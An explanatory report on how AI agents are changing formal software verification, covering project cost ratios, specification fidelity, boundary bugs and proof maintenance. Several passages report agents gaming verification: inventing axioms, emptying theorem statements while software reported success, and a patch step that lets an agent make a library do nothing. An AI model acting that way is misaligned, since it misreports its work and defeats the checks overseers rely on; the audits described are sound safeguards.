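Move is a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that control digital assets on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse a reference to data, for example by changing a value that another part of the program is still reading. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, formalised the borrow checker in Lean and proved it correct with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

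Lean's developers reported in June 2026 that the project took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines, and that it would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs after changes, reused patterns from one proof in similar ones, and handled routine cases of the proof that running a program preserves its safety. Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. Reasoning about calls between functions took two days by itself.

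The 39,000 lines are metatheory, meaning proofs about the rules of a language. They can show that the rules are sound, but a programmer could still implement those rules incorrectly in the software that blockchains run. The project therefore proves less about running code than the SymCrypt and Signal projects do.

However, this comparison is the most natural of the five because it considers one expert doing an entire job with and without an agent. Its weakness is that nobody did the job without the agent.

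### What the ratios measure

| Project | Time and cost with agents | Human baseline | Why the two differ in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver, curve25519-dalek | 11.4 hours, $466.99 | Five months, three people | The human team had to produce the contracts and arithmetic lemmas that the agent received |
| CompCert4Lean | About six weeks with one expert, 83.5 billion recorded tokens | Several dozen person-years | People created the compiler and its proof, while the agents translated them |
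| SymCrypt with Aeneas | About a week plus a few days of review for another algorithm; a few dollars per line of Rust | About six months for one component of ML-KEM | The later work had better tools and related proofs to build on |
| AlphaProof Code, Signal | Four weeks, cost undisclosed | "Years" | Nobody had done the task before, and earlier work gave the team a head start |
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | Five to six months | The baseline is an estimate for the same job |

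Three people working for five months put in about 2,500 hours, roughly 220 times CryptoProver's 11.4. For Move, the ratio is only between four and five. The systems differ in difficulty and the models in ability, but much of the gap between the ratios is probably because the researchers timed different things. The 11.4 hours cover a machine doing one stage of the work, while the 27 days for Move cover a person doing all of it.

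Both ratios could be true of the same project. Suppose people still have to do the planning and write the contracts and definitions, and that this work took a fifth of the 2,500 hours. They would spend 500 hours on it, the agent would add 11.4, and the whole job would go about five times faster. If the human part took half of the original time, the job would go only twice as fast. These shares are hypothetical because the human team published no breakdown, but they show that a large gain in one stage is a poor guide to the overall gain.

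The reports also leave out some of the human work that supported the agents. Sun and colleagues built and tuned a system of gates after auditing a failed campaign. Ho and colleagues developed Aeneas for years before agents could use it well. Later projects can reuse much of this work, so not all of it should be counted toward the first project, but a company that starts from nothing will have to do some of it itself.

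All five teams evaluated their own work to some extent. This matters little for the proofs, because anyone with the files can rerun the checker, and most of the teams have released at least part of their work. It matters more for the theorem statements, the baselines and the choice of project. In both CryptoProver's early campaign and CompCert4Lean, the software reported success, and only an audit revealed the invented axioms and the empty theorems. Auditing is therefore part of the work of producing an AI-written proof, and in CompCert4Lean, review and repair made up the largest part.

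The choice of projects also favours the agents. Three of the five concern cryptography, where the code is short and a published standard or protocol describes what it must do. The same conditions helped the HACL* and T800 chip projects succeed quickly before language models could write proofs. Teams also have less reason to publish when their agents fail, for example on a payroll system.

Even with these reservations, the projects are strong evidence for part of premise 2. Once people have decided what to prove, agents can write most of the proof for some production software, for very little money compared with an engineer's salary. There is much weaker evidence that agents remove most of the labour of verification as a whole. It is mainly the Move estimate, which suggests that an expert still needs about a quarter of the time.

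## Writing the specification and knowing that it is right

If agents can write most of the proofs, the argument for a shorter lag depends heavily on premise 3, that no other step will hold adoption back for as long as proof labour did. Specification is the obvious candidate for such a step. In the Signal project, DeepMind's researchers put most of their effort into specification, and people at Microsoft still review the main theorem statements for SymCrypt themselves. They do so because a proof is useful only if the specification matches what its writers meant.

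### Why a checker cannot judge fidelity

A specification can fail its authors in two ways. It is too weak if it accepts a program they would reject, and too strong if it rejects a program they would accept. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list, and writes down only that the output must be in order:

```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
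{
  ys := [];
}
```

This program returns an empty list for every input, and Dafny accepts it. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the program meets its specification. The obvious repairs to the specification exclude some wrong answers but still allow others, for example on the input `[2, 1, 1]`.

| Requirements so far | A wrong output they allow |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | `[]` |
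| It also has the same length as the input | `[0, 0, 0]` |
| Every element of the output also occurs in the input | `[1, 1, 1]` |
| Every element of the input also occurs in the output | `[1, 2, 2]` |
| Each element occurs equally often in both | none |

In Dafny the last requirement is `multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)`. With it, the specification allows exactly one right answer for whole numbers. But if the function sorts invoices by date, a specification like this allows two invoices with the same date to come out in either order, and the accounts department may need them in the order they arrived.

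Mistakes in a precondition are harder to notice. If the precondition requires a list to have more than ten elements and fewer than five, no call can satisfy it, and the verifier will accept any function body.

A checker can't detect where a specification differs from what its writers intended, because it only compares the program with the specification. A second person could write the specification independently, and an agent could then try to prove the two versions equivalent. This would catch many slips, since two people rarely make the same one, but not a misunderstanding they share.

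The work needed to get a faithful specification depends mostly on what exists before the project starts. Some software has a published standard or an older program to match. Other software has only tests, comments and documentation, from which someone can derive a specification. Sometimes the people concerned have not agreed on what the software should do.

### Software with a published standard

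RFC 8439, the internet standard for the ChaCha20 cipher, defines it as a fixed sequence of additions, rotations and other simple operations on 32-bit numbers, and gives worked examples. Turning such a document into a formal specification is mostly careful transcription. The source can also be a reference implementation, such as the original CompCert, which agents translated into Lean, or an instruction set, which describes what each of a processor's instructions does.

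Standards also let projects share the work of writing a specification. If ten libraries implement ChaCha20, each needs its own proof, but they can all use the same specification, and each new user may notice a mistake in it.

But a public standard does not guarantee that the software follows it. In *From Specs to Apps* (2026), Said, Morio and their colleagues compared formal models of the Signal protocol with what two messaging apps do when they run. Researchers had studied the protocol for years, but their models often left out details to keep the proofs manageable. The team added several of these details for Signal Desktop, including the byte layout of messages and the wrapper that hides a sender's identity. They then ran the app under a monitor that reports any cryptographic or network step the model does not allow.

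WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but its code is closed and nobody had published a formal model of it. The team recorded the web version's cryptographic operations and network traffic, and built a model from the recordings. This took three person-weeks, including work on the recording tools and the experiments. The team also found undocumented differences between WhatsApp's version of the protocol library and Signal's original. A team that relied on Signal's public documents could therefore have proved theorems about a protocol that WhatsApp does not quite follow.

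A model built from recordings describes what an app does, including its mistakes, and covers only the paths in the recordings. Said and Morio partly made up for this by also proving that the modelled protocol authenticates users and keeps their first shared key secret. People can judge whether they want those properties without knowing how the app works.

### Specifications taken from tests and comments

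Many open-source libraries have no standard, but their developers have written tests. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, turns one kind of test, the fuzz harness, into a specification. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes, and the harness is the short program that feeds each input to the library.

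1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor architecture. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. A tool joins this program to formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof of the theorem in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
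4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent tries to prove that.

The last step lets the agent cheat, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The system therefore penalises patches, rewards the agent for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for audit.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs covering 239 harnesses across 123 libraries. The work exposed hundreds of bugs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, one of these, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary fuzzing would be unlikely to find it. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the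 original, the proof shows that decompression always recovers the original data.

Developers got these specifications with little extra work, since they had already written the harnesses. But they wrote the harnesses for testing, and a typical one calls a few of the library's functions in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues show the consequence with a small invented library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. Its read function has a bug. It compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of the size of the part that remains.

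If a program reads a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time, 24 bytes remain after the first read. The second request is for 40 bytes, which is less than 64, so the function copies 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once per stream, so it never triggers the bug. The theorem about the harness is true and an agent can prove it, but a program that uses the library as intended can still read memory it shouldn't.

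Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with a verification harness that can make any legal sequence of calls. It reads its input two bytes at a time, one to select an operation (open, read or close) and one to supply an argument. The harness skips any operation that would break the library's rules, such as reading before opening, and keeps every requested length within the buffer's size. Every input then corresponds to some correct use of the library, and a proof about all inputs covers all correct uses. An attempt to prove the example library safe this way fails and exposes the bug.

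Agents extract the rules from the library's code and documentation. One agent writes the harness while another states the ordering rules in temporal logic, a notation for claims such as "no read occurs before the first open". The team reviewed each harness by hand and did not have to rewrite any. For 29 of the 32 libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs, the new harnesses call an average of 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, which parses JSON data, coverage rose from 6.5% to 100%.

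These percentages give only the share of functions that appear in a harness, so they are a rough measure of how much a proof would cover. A harness that calls every function once, in a fixed order, scores 100%. The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two of the most important cryptographic libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for either would be too large to review properly.

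Nobody has yet proved these better specifications, and the proofs will be harder. With a fuzz harness, the agent can follow one short sequence of calls from a fresh start, but a verification harness requires it to find an invariant that stays true after any number of calls and prove it about machine code. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the stream. Real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory and about which part of the program may use them. Lim and colleagues write that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove, but their proposal would make both harder than in OSS-Verify.

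Comments are another source of specifications. In Rust, code marked "unsafe" can do things the compiler cannot check, and Lean's developers attribute about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem to it. Programmers usually explain in a comment why such code is safe. The team behind Google's zerocopy library is building a tool, Anneal, that lets programmers state in Lean, inside the same comment, the rule the code must follow, so that an agent can prove the code obeys it. Writing down a rule they already have in mind is much less work for programmers than specifying a whole program.

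Some briefs are shorter still. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports a claim by the American fusion laboratory DIII-D that Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, took four hours to rebuild some of the laboratory's reactor-control software from a 254-word prompt and a single research paper. A brief this short is enough only if the paper defines nearly everything, or if the people who check the result know what the brief leaves out.

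### Software whose purpose people dispute

COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both definitions of fairness are reasonable, and either could be written in a few lines of Lean.

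No imperfect score can satisfy both sides if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the score flags 30 of them and 20 of the other 50, so it wrongly flags 40% of those who don't reoffend. If 30 people in the second group reoffend, it flags 18 of them and 12 of the other 70, so it wrongly flags about 17%. Mathematicians could prove that this conflict exists, but courts or legislators have to decide which kind of fairness they want.

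Ordinary business software has milder versions of this problem. A shop's sales, legal and finance departments may want different rules for refunds, and customers will do things that none of them foresaw. Metz writes in the New York Times that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Rules for public benefits are sometimes easier to specify, because a legislature has already chosen them, at least in outline. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

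An agent could still help here by showing early that two requirements contradict each other, but it could not choose between them. This limit is a particular problem for Kleppmann's forecast because he expects formal verification to spread to ordinary software, much of which has neither a standard nor settled requirements.

### How well models write specifications

In 2026, agents achieved near-perfect scores on VERINA and CLEVER when they were given the specifications and only had to meet them. Those scores do not measure how well agents write correct specifications. Both benchmarks also include a task in which the model writes a specification from an English description of a small program.

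VERINA evaluates a model's specification mainly by testing whether its preconditions and postconditions accept correct examples and reject incorrect ones. In the original 2025 study, the best model succeeded on about half the tasks. CLEVER is stricter because the model has to prove in Lean that its specification is equivalent to a human-written one that was hidden while it wrote its own. In the original study, no method completed every stage, including producing a verified program, for more than one of the 161 problems.

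CLEVER's result is hard to interpret because a model could write a good specification and then fail to prove it equivalent to the human one. Agents in 2026 are so much better at proof that a new run would separate bad specifications from failed proofs. Both benchmarks also depend on the human specification being right, which was not always the case in the vericoding benchmark.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, including nine in the database SQLite. Each bug broke a rule that the program was supposed to follow. In some trials the model had to work out the rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it.

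| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |

The proofs were informal, so no proof assistant checked them, but the result is still relevant to specification. When given a statement of what the code should do, the model nearly always found where the code failed to do it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers supplied the rule that the bug broke and so indicated where to look.

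Models are also getting better at inferring the rules. When they reviewed the code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

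Mehta reports a large case of autoformalization in mathematics, in which the company Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel can confirm that the proofs are valid, but someone still has to compare the definitions with the originals, because a theorem about a wrongly defined object can have a valid proof.

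A dispute over a physics theory shows how a specification can go wrong even when experts are watching. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the Lean proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description accepts only if the solver also proves further properties. If the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof contains no errors.

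Benchmarks of small programs also leave out the hardest part of the work, which is dealing with ambiguous specifications. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists these among the things future benchmarks need to include. VERINA and CLEVER can score a model only because each problem has an agreed answer.

### Ways to check a specification

The easiest check is to try the specification on examples. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, the sorting function's specification should accept the output `[1, 2, 3]` and reject an empty list. Wrong outputs matter more than right ones, because a specification that is too weak still accepts all the right ones. This check misses any kind of wrong output that nobody thought to include. It is also hard to apply to properties that cover unlimited cases, such as "no attacker can ever learn the key".

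Another check is to damage the code on purpose. A tool makes small changes, such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "greater than", and an agent tries to prove each damaged version correct. If the agent succeeds, either the change was harmless or the specification does not cover what that line does. For example, an agent could prove that a sorting program that returns an empty list meets the specification that only requires the output to be in order, which would reveal the problem. But the method can only damage code that exists, so if the programmer and the person who wrote the specification both forgot that invoices with the same date should keep their order, no damaged version will reveal the omission. A failed proof is also ambiguous, since the agent may have given up before finding a proof that exists.

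Old bugs, like the two that DeepMind's team put back into the Signal code, make more realistic tests of a specification. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes similar cases from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, in which a formal specification distinguishes buggy code from its later fix but the project's own tests do not. People already knew about all these bugs, though, and a specification that catches them may miss new ones, especially if its author had the known bugs in mind.

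People who can't read Lean can ask a model to translate the specification back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. This works best if the translating model has not been given the request. Even then, the translation may describe what the specification was probably supposed to mean instead of what it actually means. For example, a model may translate a definition called `Sorted` as "the list is in order" even if the definition is wrong. Replacing the names with neutral ones would help, as would asking for examples that the specification allows, but the reader still has to notice what is missing from a fluent description.

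Expert review can catch mistakes of any kind, including a wrong idea of what users need, but it depends on the scarcest people and gets less reliable as the text gets longer. An expert can read SymCrypt's 2,827 essential lines closely, whereas Lim and colleagues would not attempt a harness for OpenSSL. Agents can compare definitions line by line and flag suspicious ones, as they did when an audit of the CompCert translation found theorem statements that the translators had emptied of content. Their usefulness depends on having something to compare with. The CompCert auditors had the original, but the reviewer of a new specification often has only a conversation with a customer.

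### False security and faster correction

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security if AI also automates the specifications, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The same article says that Antithesis, a testing company, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests. Both companies sell human expertise or tests, so they benefit if automatic proof has limits. Still, the small library with the faulty read function shows that the danger is real. A developer who sees such a library labelled "verified" will probably not ask how many times the harness called it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the assumption that formal output can't contain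 careless AI work.

The best reply is that writing a specification and trying to prove it is a good way to find mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise the code of a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but stress that it doesn't show the code is now correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

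seL4 provides older evidence for the reply. Its proofs led the team to correct the specification many times, in some cases only after months or years of work. If an agent can attempt the same proof in a day, the authors learn about such mistakes while they still remember why they wrote the specification that way.

Failed proofs mainly reveal specifications that are false, too strong or in conflict with the code. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds, often sooner because there is less to prove. Faster proof therefore helps correct the first group of mistakes but can hide weak specifications, which seem to be what Andronick and Klein warn about. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can also make the proof easier by changing what has to be proved, as the axioms invented in the early curve25519-dalek campaign showed.

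Cheap proofs can also help teams find weak specifications, if they spend some of the savings on checking whether damaged versions of the code can still be proved correct. At $4.14 each, the cost of the ChaCha20 proof, 100 attempts would cost about $414, although failed attempts may well cost more than successful ones. This check was impractical when each proof took an expert several months. None of the projects described so far reports doing it systematically, so its value on large systems is still unknown.

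For software with a published standard, specification is unlikely to take as long as proof once did. People needed only a few days to review the work on an additional SymCrypt algorithm, and even seL4's abstract specification, which was not based on a standard, took far less work than the proofs. For libraries without a standard, developers can already get weak guarantees with almost no specification work, but stronger ones depend on proofs that nobody has completed. Premise 3 is weakest for business software with disputed or changing requirements, where agreeing on what they want could easily take people longer than a proof would have.

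## Connecting proved code to running systems and keeping proofs current

Even a proof against the right specification covers only part of a running system. The proved code depends on an operating system, a compiler and the programs it exchanges data with, and few of these have proofs of their own. Engineers therefore also have to make the proved code fit the rest of the system and keep its proof valid as the code, the tools and the surroundings change. If either task takes as long as proof labour once did, premise 3 fails.

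### Bugs where proved and unproved code meet

The best evidence about poor fits comes from distributed systems, which run on several machines that have to agree on shared data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and made calls to the operating system fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all.

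| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's example clients was true whatever the client did |
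| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server was written on the assumption that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but networks may deliver a request in several parts. When saving a snapshot of its data to disk, Verdi also erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. In another case, a function from proved Rocq code ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof was valid but did not cover memory use. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could crash or hang a server.

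Bugs in verification tools could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's download contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The build program then misread the error message and reported that the code had passed. The build program would have passed any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. Both mistakes were outside the part of the verifier that does the logical reasoning.

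IronFleet's developers dispute one of the specification bugs. Their code ignores duplicate requests, but the specification did not require this, and Fonseca and colleagues could disable the feature by changing seven lines without breaking the proof. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that damages the code at random and reruns the verifier. It found the same gap, but it needed an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another, so this way of testing a specification can be slow.

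They searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols. Protocols of this kind are known to be hard to implement. In a sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, 12 concerned the protocol. These counts can't be compared directly, since the unproved systems were much larger and had far more users to report bugs. But the proofs seem to have removed the kind of mistake they were meant to.

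The study is mildly encouraging for adoption. The code at the boundary was usually a few hundred lines, which a team can test thoroughly, and a testing kit built by Fonseca and colleagues detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Teams can also extend the proof to cover more of the system. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs, and its proof establishes that every message fits into a network packet, a limit that Verdi's servers exceeded. Agents that reduce the work of proving code should also make these extensions easier, as long as someone can accurately describe how networks and disks behave.

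### Testing after proof

A stronger objection is that Antithesis's own tests found further defects after formal verification. Will Wilson, who runs the company, also points out that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. Inc. Russia's summary of his account doesn't identify the code, the defects or the proved properties. The defects may have been in a shim layer, in a specification or in code that the proof never covered, and each would need a different remedy.

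According to *Startup Antithesis turns years of real-world chaos into hours of simulated mayhem* (Lazarus, 2026), Antithesis runs its customers' software in a simulation and injects hardware failures, network faults and odd timing. It therefore looks for the kind of bug that Fonseca and colleagues found at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses bugs in production versions of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, and argues that "specifications are not code". Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had proved that these versions follow it, so the bugs are evidence that verifying only the design is not enough. The article also concedes that developers who started without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs.

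In November 2026 the company combined the two approaches. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how it used AI, the specification language TLA+ and its own testing platform to model two production Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp. One of the article's main questions is how to tell whether the model matches the software. It introduces trace validation, which compares recordings of the running program with what the model allows. Hillel Wayne, who joined the company that autumn, presents proof and testing in his announcement (Antithesis, 2026) as methods with different trade-offs, and rejects the idea that proof is simply a more advanced stage of testing. On this view, which fits the 2017 study well, a company that adopts proof still has to pay for testing.

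### Four routes into existing code

A proof can reach a product by four main routes. The route affects where the boundary lies and what developers have to do.

| Route | Example | What developers have to do | What they trust besides the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the code in a proof language | HACL*, Fiat-Crypto | Accept generated code in place of their own | The proof tool, the program that generates the code and usually a C compiler |
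| Translate production code into a proof assistant | SymCrypt, from Rust to Lean | Write code that the translator supports and mark where the proof stops | The translator, the Rust compiler, Lean's kernel and hand-written models of some functions |
| Annotate the code in place | curve25519-dalek in Verus | Keep specifications and proofs in the source files | The verifier, its solver and the Rust compiler |
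| Prove the compiled program | OSS-Verify, AlphaProof Code | Change nothing in the source, but fix the exact build | The proof checker and models of the processor and operating system |

Rewriting gives the prover the cleanest code to work on, and for years it was the usual route for verified cryptography. But Ho and colleagues report that engineers distrust the generated code because they fear that a product team could never own, change or maintain it. Adopters of EverCrypt, a library built this way, commonly kept their own unproved code for detecting processor features and choosing between versions of an algorithm. Speed is not the main obstacle. In the SymCrypt team's tests, the fastest verified version of ML-KEM was built this way and ran the main operations two to three times as fast as SymCrypt's C code, though HACL*'s version of FrodoKEM was about 12 times slower than the reference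 code.

Translation lets engineers keep writing in an ordinary programming language. This mattered for SymCrypt, whose Rust code has to offer the same interface as the old C code, share data structures with it, run inside the Windows kernel and stay within tight memory limits. The proof had to accommodate these requirements, so the team restructures awkward code only after translating it into Lean. For example, a Lean command can move a repeated calculation into a separate function and prove that the new version gives the same result as the original.

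The drawback is a larger trusted base. The translator, Aeneas, cannot handle concurrency or raw pointers, which refer directly to places in memory, so people have to describe such functions by hand. SymCrypt erases secret keys with a function of this kind, and the proof assumes that it sets every byte to zero. The team also needed models of 133 processor operations. It wrote 122 of them in ordinary Rust and left the other 11 as axioms, and it tests its models against real hardware where it can. The proof does not cover the C interface, and the theorems hold only if callers meet the stated preconditions. Judging by the 2017 study, a team should test the trusted base hardest.

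Annotation puts the specification, the proof and the code in one file. A programmer who edits a function immediately sees its specification but also has to deal with the proof, which can be a heavy burden. In *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the average proof task for the memory manager of Asterinas, a Rust operating-system kernel, involves 193 lines of specification and 195 lines of proof. Verus also lets a programmer assume a fact or exempt a function from checking, so reviewers have to look for these assumptions and exemptions in every change.

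Proving the compiled program correct requires the least from its developers, who don't need to know about the proof. It also removes the compiler from the trusted base. But Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V programs, and RBC-Ukraine reports that the method so far handles only single-threaded, statically linked programs in a modelled Linux environment. Most phones and servers have ARM or Intel processors, so they run a different binary, and a proof about the RISC-V version can't rule out an error that another compiler introduced.

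A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the whole set has about 180 million. A new compiler version or a different optimization setting can change thousands of instructions even if the source stays the same. Anyone who wants the guarantee for the next release then has to redo the proof. This route would hardly be practical without agents to do that work.

Which of the four is best depends on the product. A rewrite suits a small routine with a stable interface, because few people will need to edit the new code. Translation or annotation is more realistic for code that a team changes every week. Proof of the binary could help with old libraries whose maintainers have no time for formal methods.

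### Proofs in different tools

Large products will probably contain parts that were proved in different ways, and those proofs do not combine automatically. Suppose one team proves an encryption library correct in Verus, and another proves in Lean that a messaging app keeps its messages secret as long as the library works. To combine the results, someone has to restate the library's contract in Lean and add it as an axiom. The combined guarantee then depends on Verus, on Lean and on a translation that neither tool has checked. If Verus and the Lean model handle integer overflow differently, the app can still be wrong even though both proofs are valid.

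The field has dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C alone, along with rival models of memory and concurrency, a problem Galois calls "Formal Babel". Proofs combine well inside a carefully designed family of tools. For example, one toolchain for proving C programs uses the same definition of C as the CompCert compiler. Similarly, SymCrypt's experimental implementation of HPKE, a standard for public-key encryption, combines seven verified algorithms or families of algorithms, and Lean can check the connections because all the specifications are in Lean.

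Galois proposes that each major language should have one shared formal definition, that compilers should come with proofs, and that verification tools should build on common foundations instead of multiplying. Galois sells this kind of work, and it gives neither a cost nor a date for the proposal. AI agents moved most of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, which makes the proposal more realistic than it was. But persuading the maintainers of competing tools to adopt the same definition is harder than translating one.

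For now, the lack of a common framework matters more for a whole product than for a single verified component. A company that wants an end-to-end guarantee has to choose one family of tools early or do the extra work of connecting proofs from different tools.

### Why small changes break proofs

Once the proved part is in the product, the second task is to keep its proof current. A proof contains facts about how the code works, and these can become false even when the code stays correct. Suppose a programmer changes the earlier maximum function so that the counter `n` starts at 0 instead of 1. The function now compares the first element with itself and still returns the right answer. But the invariant `1 <= n` is false when the loop starts, so Dafny rejects the program. Changing the invariant to `0 <= n` repairs the proof.

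In a large system, the same thing happens to facts that many proofs share. If a kernel's list of threads must always be in order of priority, hundreds of lemmas may use that fact, and switching to a faster but unordered list would break them all. This is how a change to less than 5% of seL4's code could take a person-year of work. Changing a function's contract also affects the proof of every caller, because those proofs rely on the old postcondition.

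Proofs can also fail when nobody has touched the code. Solver-backed verifiers search for proofs using rules of thumb and a time limit, so a new version of the solver may search in a different order and fail to prove a step that the old version proved easily. Languages and libraries change as well. A later release of Verus required programmers to state why certain loops end, which older proofs had not done. Liu and colleagues report that people had to revise more than 400 lines of one set of small test programs to keep it compatible with Verus. The team working on the Asterinas memory manager had to adapt its verification code to changes in Verus eight times in six months.

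### How well agents keep proofs current

Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a proof that failed when only the prover had changed. He is chief product officer of AdaCore, which supplies tools for SPARK, a form of the Ada language with a built-in verifier. Seven years earlier he had proved some code that moves data between memory buffers. The code was still correct, but the latest prover no longer accepted it. He estimated that the repair would take several days of concentrated work, and he had put it off for years because he found it hard to justify the time for code he already knew was right.

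In 2026 he gave the job to an agent, along with a blog post about the original proof and a few general hints. The agent finished in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. In a second session, it simplified the proof enough to cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

This is a single success, reported by a company that sells the tools, and the conditions were favourable. The specification was settled, the code needed no change, and the file already contained many assertions explaining why each step was right. But comparing hours would understate the benefit, because the repair took several days with the agent and would not have happened without it.

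There is much less systematic evidence. Liu and colleagues tested KVerus, a system that gives a language model the relevant definitions and lemmas from a project, along with current Verus documentation. They deleted finished proofs from three multi-file projects, left the shared lemmas in place and asked the model to write the missing proofs. KVerus proved 183 of 359 targets (51.0%). The same model, given repeated attempts but not the extra information, proved 16 (4.5%). On the Asterinas memory manager, the hardest of the three projects, KVerus proved 52 of 166 targets (31.3%).

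In these figures, a target counts as proved if any of three runs succeeded. The figures also measure how well the system writes a missing proof, whereas a maintainer starts from an old proof that almost works, and repairing that is probably easier. The system used Claude Sonnet 4.0, which was far behind the best models of late 2026. The 31.3% is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could do.

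In a second experiment, closer to a test of maintenance, Liu and colleagues ran KVerus and the older system AutoVerus with the same model on 313 small programs under three releases of Verus.

| Verus release | Proved by AutoVerus | Proved by KVerus |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 234 | 254 |
| June 2025 | 187 | 217 |
| August 2025 | 178 | 251 |

AutoVerus lost almost a quarter of its successes in less than five months. Its instructions contained fixed examples that had gone out of date. KVerus looks up the current documentation and had lost only 1.2% by August, though its loss in June was about 15%. An agent can adapt to a new tool only if someone has written down what changed, so when the documentation lags behind, people have to give KVerus the relevant changes to Verus by hand.

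Counterexamples can also help. The system in *ExVerus* (2026) looks for concrete values on which a failed proof breaks down and uses them to find a better invariant. For the altered maximum function, `n = 0` would point to the faulty line. The system reportedly succeeded more often and cost less than its rivals on several sets of Verus problems. Like KVerus, however, it mainly repairs a model's own failed attempts, and proofs that a new release has broken may fail in other ways.

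Industrial users report the same tendency without measuring it. Ho and colleagues write that agents spare them much of the tedium of updating SymCrypt's proofs as code and tools change, and they have written instructions for the agents on repairing proofs after an Aeneas update. A proper test would replay several years of changes to a verified project and record how often an agent restored the proof without changing the specification, and at what cost.

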